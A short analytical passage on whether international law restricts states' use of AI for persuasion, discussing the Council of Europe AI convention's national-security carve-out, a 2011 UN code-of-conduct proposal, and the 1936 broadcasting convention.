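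States do not seem to be negotiating a treaty specifically on their use of AI for persuasion. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, asks its members to protect people's ability to form opinions freely. But it does not require them to apply its rules to activities that protect their national security, and a government could try to claim that covert influence abroad is such an activity. In 2011 Russia, China and two other states proposed a code of conduct at the UN to curb information that undermines other countries' political and social stability. A treaty with that wording could cover an accurate report on election fraud as well as a fake video. It would also revive the dispute over what counts as interference that divided members of the 1936 broadcasting convention in the 1980s.
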